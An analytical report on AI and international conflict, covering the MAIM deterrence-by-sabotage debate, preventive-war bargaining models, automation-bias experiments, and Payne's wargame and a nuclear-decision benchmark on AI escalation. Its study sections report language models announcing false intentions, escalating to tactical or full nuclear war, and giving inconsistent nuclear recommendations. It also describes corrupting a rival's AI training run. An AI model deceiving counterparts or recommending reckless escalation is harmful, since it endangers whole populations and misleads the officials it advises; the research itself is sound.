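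*AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that a nuclear war that most people survived would set back the world economy but leave most technical knowledge intact. The surviving powers would be more frightened and more hostile to each other, so they would be more likely to rush the development of powerful AI and less willing to consider a pause.

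## Would states go to war to stop a rival's AI?

A government that thought a rival was close to superintelligence might fear that the rival would lose control of the system, or would keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either fear could lead the government to wreck the project before it succeeded. RAND's researchers listed preventive war among their six unlikely routes to a major war, but some AI researchers see attacks on AI projects as a predictable result of the AI race.

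Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Strategists worry most that AGI could take over AI research and improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months would become permanent. The leading country could then develop weapons and defences that no other could match, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage.

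### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known account of how states would respond to a rival's AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, and that each would threaten to sabotage its rivals' attempts. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

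Suppose China learns that an American company is about to let a huge number of AI agents design their successors without human help. China could first secretly corrupt the training run. If the company continued, China could launch open cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect such attacks, neither has much to gain from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down.

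Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, but under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a project it considers an imminent threat. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

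Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that governments make such a standoff more stable, for example by discussing red lines and letting each other inspect data centres. Critics often conflate the two, but one can accept the prediction and still think the result would be dangerous.

### Would the threat work?

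Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's supporters admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or designing a better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable intelligence service could find out.

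*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also notes that plans to stop AI by force assume there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections, rivals would have months or years.

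Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Companies can hand research over to AI gradually, and each step may look much like the last, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. But taking down a power grid is an obvious act of aggression, while a company that gives its AI a slightly larger share of the research may not think it is approaching any limit.

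Developers could make sabotage harder by spreading a training run over many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this difficult in the near term, because the largest data centres need a lot of space, give off a lot of heat and depend on fragile supply chains. Delaney adds that an attacker might not need to destroy the hardware. If China claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the United States might not trust that model for military work, even if the claim were false. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences improved so much that covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left and the standoff would become far more dangerous.

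In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney directly challenge the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argue that retaliation would be less reliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja consider both points irrelevant, because sabotage can stop a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. But when saboteurs are hard to identify, a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary fire or software fault.

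Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raise perhaps the most awkward objection, which is that MAIM gives a determined government little reason to stop, because a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that the cost of protecting their projects would slow them and reveal their intentions. They may be right, but MAIM would then delay superintelligence at the risk of a fight, rather than deter those states from pursuing it.

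Delaney estimates the odds for a case in which the United States is ahead:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. They also give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This outcome is the most likely to lead to war, but it might not, because the attacks could be limited to computer networks. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and small changes to each would alter the result a good deal.

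### Why a weakening state might fight

A state that expects to grow weaker may fight now because it cannot trust its rival to keep today's bargain once the rival is stronger. The American political scientist James Fearon described this problem between two states in 1995, and Goldstein later described it between people and AI.

In Fearon's model, the states dispute something worth 1 unit a year. The rising state has probability p₁ of winning a war this year and p₂ from next year onwards. A war settles the dispute permanently and costs the declining state c. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values next year compared with this year. The declining state attacks now if:

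δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The condition comes from comparing war with the best peace the declining state could get. Fighting now is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will offer no more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is worth δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c] today. The declining state does better by fighting now if the first amount exceeds the sum of the other two, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula.

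If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.9 and c = 1, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.01, so war follows. With this δ, owning the prize forever is worth 10 units. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning it today, so war is worth 6 − 1 = 5 units. Peace offers at most 1 unit this year and nothing afterwards, because a 10% chance of winning next year would be worth 1 unit, which equals the cost of the war.

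The formula applies only if the declining state would be willing to fight next year, which requires p₂ + c(1 − δ) ≤ 1, so in this example c can be at most 1. If c is higher, the declining state will give up everything next year without a fight, and its options have to be compared directly.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
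| 1 | 5 | 1 | War |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 20 | −14 | 1 | Peace |

A preventive war is therefore much less attractive when nuclear retaliation is likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the declining state would lose 1 unit from conventional fighting and another 100 from nuclear retaliation. A 4% chance of retaliation raises its expected loss to 5, and if the chance is any higher, the state does better by not attacking.

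However, the peace in the bottom row is harsh for the declining state, which keeps the prize for a year and then surrenders it. Leaders who expected that might gamble on a war they would probably lose, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. They might also look for an attack that takes fewer resources. A cyberattack that takes almost none can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, and a low risk of retaliation might not deter them.

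The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning grew from 40% to 90% in ten yearly steps of five points, the left side of the formula would be 0.005 at the first step, below the 0.01 on the right. Later steps would be even safer, so the two states could reach a new settlement every year. AI that improved itself within months would be dangerous partly because it would leave no time for gradual adjustment.

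A promise that the stronger side could not break would also help. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. But Washington might not want to accept such a binding limit, and Beijing would need a way to check that the AI followed the rule.

### How large and lasting the lead would be

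*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume of five essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree about the main danger. Fearon, writing thirty years after his model, doubts that the first state to build AGI could dominate a country with well-protected nuclear weapons.

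Fearon's argument rests on the ability of nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it or force it to disarm, despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon sees no reason why growth driven by AGI would change that. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a city in advance. He compares earlier conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can therefore win.

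In terms of Fearon's 1995 model, AGI might greatly improve a state's chances of winning a dispute over distant territory but hardly improve its chances of conquering a nuclear power. He therefore thinks neither a frantic race nor a preventive attack is justified. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys public trust.

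Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of warfare. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 looks brilliant in retrospect, but the French and British might have surrounded the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. A superhuman planner could have found the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led the other side to develop jammers, nets and other defences. Weisiger adds that conquest does not guarantee political control, as the United States learned in Iraq and Afghanistan.

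Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that these examples concern a single clever plan or a single new weapon. They expect the leader's main advantage to be how fast it invents and fields one breakthrough after another, so that a rival would still be countering the first when the fifth arrived. Fearon responds that inventions need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions by organisations that often disagree. Both sides agree that ideas alone would not be enough, but they disagree about how much AI could speed up everything that follows an idea.

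Some of the evidence will come from economics, where RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish a temporary lead in AGI from one that reinforces itself. A temporary lead would be a poor reason for war, because rivals could wait and catch up. In the last essay of the RAND and Perry World House volume, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the United States and China to reach major milestones so close together that neither could reshape the world before the other catches up. They also think the leader would be too unsure how long its advantage would last to take dramatic risks.

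However, nuclear weapons protect only the states that have them. Weisiger accepts that AGI could widen the gap between advanced armed forces and the rest. A country without nuclear weapons might have good reason to fear a neighbour's lead in AI, but it would be less able to attack an American or Chinese data centre.

### Whether rivals could see it coming

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the volume, considers uncertainty more dangerous than AGI. She expects a long period in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are. The early nuclear age was similar, and it produced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore thinks rapid progress could be safer than slow progress, as long as governments can follow it through measures such as published test results and counts of computing power. Once AGI arrived, rivals might use it to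 simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret their actions.

Kreps's argument conflicts with the bargaining model. Faster progress would shorten the period of confusion, but it would also shift power more suddenly, which makes a settlement harder to reach. Openness could solve part of the problem, but a race encourages secrecy, and Kreps acknowledges that a state that shares information may lose out to one that hides it. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That is much later than 2032, the median estimate that American security practitioners gave in 2026 for human-level AI.

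In his chapter, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, disagrees with her about speed. He writes that competition already leads companies to cut corners, with outside experts once given months to test some new models before release and later given days or weeks. He expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might then strike on incomplete information. He notes that the superpowers had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but the balance in AI can shift within weeks.

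The contributors also disagree about how much outsiders can learn. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because companies have commercial reasons to announce them. But they think it is hard to tell whether a system has a military purpose, since civilian and military AI can be almost identical. Inspectors would have to examine software and data that also reveal commercial and military secrets. Brundage is more hopeful because advanced training needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a small group of manufacturers, so inspectors could at least account for the chips. Tracking chips would expose a large secret project more reliably than a small one that relied on a better algorithm.

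### What leaders would have to believe

Karl Mueller, the RAND political scientist who helped write the early critique of MAIM, argues in his chapter that decisions to attack depend on what leaders expect AGI to do, whatever it can really do, so a government could go to war over a decisive advantage that AGI would not actually provide. For war to happen, the race would have to give leaders a reason to attack, and they would then have to decide that attacking was worth the risk. He notes that states and leaders have always had plenty of grievances, yet wars between states are rare.

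Mueller doubts that Chinese leaders would necessarily want to stop American AI. They might prefer to let the United States pay for the breakthroughs, copy them and try to put them to better use, in which case spying would serve them better than sabotage. But a state that believed it was losing permanently might accept damage to its own AI industry to do greater damage to its rival's, so threatening to retaliate in kind would do little to deter it.

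Exercises provide some evidence that beliefs about AI affect how aggressively governments respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises at RAND in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first country to have it favoured a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) describes a strategy game in which teams play governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

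Players in an exercise risk nothing, and the designers decide how powerful the imaginary AI is, so these results cannot show how often real governments would attack. But they support Weisiger's warning that the race will destabilise politics mainly if leaders accept exaggerated claims about AI. Many of those claims come from the companies building it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage, a claim that analysts in Beijing can also read. Mueller advises the US government not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he admits that its statements get less attention than those of companies trying to attract investment.

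### Alternatives to racing and sabotage

*Against racing to AGI* disputes that trying to be first serves a country's own interests. Racing makes an accident or a loss of control more likely, and the winner would suffer too. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a related paper, "The Manhattan Trap", in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. A rival has a strong reason to stop the leader by force if victory brings total dominance, and there is less reason to take the risks of racing if it brings much less.

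That reasoning is strong as advice to two governments acting together, but a single government may fear that its restraint will hand the lead to its rival. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* shows this problem with a simple model of the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. The result depends on the payoffs assumed in the model, which nobody has measured. A reliable way to catch and punish cheating could change those payoffs.

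Brundage proposes common safety and security rules, backed by inspections and penalties. He accepts that, in an extreme case, a coalition might threaten force against a state that broke the rules. That threat would resemble MAIM, except that every government would know the rules in advance and the attackers would have to point to a specific violation. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI to carry digital marks or use distinct hardware. Such marks could make AI weapons easier to count, but they would not reassure a government that feared a superintelligence built by a civilian company.

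Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten severe retaliation, or make peace more attractive by sharing technology and information. Some of these measures conflict, since openness about a project also helps an enemy target it. He favours steps that would not alarm other states, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace a cyberattack.

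*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working after an attack, and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. The United States would not try to win the race or slow it. Frelinger and Mueller borrow from the Cold War, when stability improved once nuclear forces could survive a first strike. They reason that if a country can survive coming second, its leaders have less reason to attack whoever is ahead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also wants resilience, but adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

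Resilience would do little to prevent a loss of control, and it conflicts directly with MAIM, because Rideout requires AI projects that can withstand sabotage while MAIM requires projects that remain vulnerable to it. Delaney says governments that want MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of computer security. The advice to limit security would alarm Christiano, who wants development to pause until companies can protect their models from theft, because weaknesses that let in saboteurs also let in thieves. Whichever approach a government prefers, Delaney recommends research on verification, so that rivals could confirm that a project had stopped without bombing it.

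## Do people defer to machines in a crisis, and do machines escalate?

Leaders who face a missile alarm, or who are considering an attack on a rival's AI project, may soon have an AI system's assessment in front of them. Rules on human control rely on a person to reject the assessment when it is wrong. How well they protect against error depends on how often people do so and how often AI systems recommend force. Researchers have tested both, but mostly in separate experiments, and with students, members of the public or outside experts instead of the people who would decide.

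People can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. The systems had misidentified the planes, and the crews relied on the automatic settings by default. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

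### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied which adviser participants got, whether it was described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

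Members of the public changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Well-tested advisers persuaded them more often than untested ones. Participants had no general preference for AI advice. They followed well-tested humans more often than well-tested AI, but they followed AI that was still in testing more often than untrained human analysts.

Experience with AI mattered too. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time when the advice came from an algorithm. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. On this account, people in the middle group know enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If that is right, the Pentagon may have moved many of its staff into this riskier group by giving them all access to leading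 models.

Some participants probably had sensible reasons for changing their answers, however. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept help. An officer who has trained for years on radar tracks needs the advice less and is better able to check it.

Kahn and her co-authors ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's answer by eye.

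| Result | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to accept a wrong answer. They were no better at accepting a right one, a null result that Kahn and colleagues had not expected. But the bottom row probably exaggerates how much either group distrusted AI. Kahn and colleagues describe the figures as covering only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer. Yet the published total of 516 is close to the expected number of all rounds with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets, five easier rounds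 each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed and the cadet had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' better performance, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the public. They also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The adjusted estimates account for skill, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI, but none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets made the difference, possibly their training or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

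The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as well-tested as for untested ones, while the comparison group did so only slightly more often. Trusting well-tested advisers more is sensible if the label is accurate, but in the experiment the "well-tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest. An officer in a command post would also depend on what the supplier and the testers said about the software.

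These results come from undergraduates who will become junior officers, so they are only a rough guide to how generals or presidents would act. The test also covered only one form of automation bias, acting on a machine's bad advice. It could not measure how often people overlook a danger because the machine has not reported it.

### A test based on Petrov's dilemma

*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment much closer to a nuclear decision. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

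The fifth crisis put participants in a position like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. The indicators looked fairly reassuring, but an AI system, whose output the researcher had rigged, put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one glaring error during the earlier crises.

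The effect is large, but the groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 people launched, respectively. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a person, so the experiment cannot distinguish trust in machines from trust in any adviser with a good record.

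Even so, four correct answers led many people to set aside evidence they could read for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found a similar pattern in other fields, where people made more of these errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the worry that officers could come to believe a very reliable warning system is infallible.

The result for the group that saw the AI fail suggests that including simulated failures in training would be a simple remedy. But the experiment did not test whether those participants would also have dismissed a correct warning, as the Vincennes crew dismissed a correct identification. If so, the training could replace one mistake with another.

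The effect could be weaker in a real crisis, because leaders might examine the evidence far more carefully than survey respondents do and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It could also be stronger, because they would be under more stress and might face thousands of indicators instead of 25. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried a more realistic format, a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis in which participants, including military advisers, received uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs.

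Erskine and Miller argue that conversational AI's fluent language leads people to think it is seeking the truth and weighing its recommendations, when it is producing statistically likely text. Leaders who believed that might defer to it more readily, or feel less responsible for the outcome. The aircraft experiments could not test this, because their advisers only identified the aircraft.

### Security experts against early chatbots

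The risk also depends on what the machines advise. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but few others have made this comparison.

In the game, Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The teams first advised the president on when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended a response. They could choose from 21 actions across the two stages, none of them nuclear. Each model simulated whole teams in separate games rather than playing against the experts.

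GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to human behaviour. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese boats when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

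The simulated teams also argued very little, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions, so a government could not have used these models to learn how a hawkish cabinet would differ from a cautious one.

Some teams of human experts heard that the AI weapon was highly accurate, and others heard that it was less accurate. The description of the crew's training also varied. Neither difference significantly changed the experts' recommendations. This suggests that they gave little weight to information about how well the weapon worked, though it doesn't amount to blind faith in AI. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

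### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it.

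Each model therefore played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. The table gives the number of sides that reached each level at least once, converted from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 | 4 | 1, by choice |
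| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through the accident rule |

Claude made the most threats of strategic attack but never went to full nuclear war. It usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further after the conflict turned nuclear. Gemini was erratic and once chose full war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained when there was no deadline, and even when it escalated, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

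A widely repeated figure from the study is that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. It does not mean that the models started an all-out nuclear war 95% of the time. It means that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. (Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which is a much milder step.)

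Even the 95% of games counted as tactical nuclear use could include some in which no nuclear weapon was used. Each option on the ladder has a score, which the models did not see, and any score of 450 or more counts as tactical use. Limited nuclear use scores 450, but a threat of strategic attack scores 850 and a final nuclear warning scores 950.

**The accident rule.** Payne added accidents to the game to reflect the mistakes and miscommunication of a real crisis. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. That side knew the change was unintended, but its opponent saw only the result. If the chance is 10% each time, ten nuclear-level actions have about a 65% chance of producing at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

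Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from this rule, which turned a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had not chosen full war in either game, but it had taken enormous risks by choosing actions that a single accident could turn into catastrophe. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full war in the tournament.

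Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had an earlier deadline that the models knew about. GPT-5.2 played six sides in the open-ended games and reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of them. With a deadline, it did so on all eight. It lost every open-ended game against a rival model but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won six out of six open-ended games but only two out of six with a deadline.

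In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won outright. A safety test with no deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look far more cautious than it was. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, including fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

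The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won the game, so a threat could bring instant victory. Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but the scoring gave models little reason to concede. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model that behaved recklessly in that role was partly acting as the briefing described.

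The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, because all three faced the same rules and each played both leaders. There were too few games for the exact percentages to mean much, but the study is good evidence that the choice of model can matter a great deal, and that a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

### The same question asked five times

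*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on many short scenarios instead of a long game. Researchers from CSIS and the data company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises. They produced 9,514 versions by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

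In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

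A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A president who received one answer could not tell that another attempt might have produced a different one. A model can also give consistent answers without showing restraint, as Gemini did.

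On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and a state such as Pakistan openly relies on the threat of early nuclear use. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for three of them, by 4 to 8 percentage points, but had no significant effect on the other five. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

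Models that were cautious in a crisis were not always cautious on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The models almost always advised states against building nuclear weapons.

These results look very different from Payne's, even though both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from repetition. If each side in a game chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently on every turn, a typical game of 16 turns would involve 32 choices and have about a 46% chance of at least one nuclear strike (1 − 0.981³²). The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a contest, while Jensen's gave one piece of advice and weren't competing.

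### From a model's answer to a government's decision

Tests like these can show a model's tendencies, how sensitive it is to wording and how it differs from other models. The results are useful to a ministry choosing software, as long as it tests the exact system it plans to use. Jensen and colleagues warn that the same model may behave differently once a ministry has added its own instructions, documents and tools. Developers have also released stronger models since both studies, and these may behave differently too.

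No test of a model on its own can show what a government would do with its advice. An analyst might delete a reckless recommendation before anyone senior saw it, or quote it without saying where it came from. A president might ask only for military options and never learn that the model would have recommended negotiation. Multiple-choice tests also hide advice that doesn't fit the listed options. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 19% of the crisis answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

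It would also be a mistake to multiply results from the two kinds of experiment, such as the 1.9% rate of nuclear recommendations and the 31% of participants who followed one, because participants in the Petrov-style experiment had first seen the AI give good advice four times and made the decision alone. Nobody knows what a group of experienced advisers would do with a recommendation that most of them found shocking. A better experiment would put officials in a crisis lasting several rounds, give some of them advice from a current model and others the same advice from a person, and record their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of this kind, and for experts to answer the benchmark's questions to provide a human standard for comparison.

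No such standard exists yet for nuclear threats. The models' answers would look ordinary if experienced officials would also recommend a threat in 15% of these scenarios, but if officials would do so in only 2%, every model in the benchmark would be far more aggressive than the people it was advising.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data and helps to identify targets. The software company Palantir built it. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In an earlier trial, an American army unit of 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

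According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many teams worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. But the pace strengthens the objection that human approval alone guarantees little checking.

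One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

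Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir and Anthropic had agreed in late 2024 to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Outside researchers will struggle to establish Claude's role if the head of the company does not know it.

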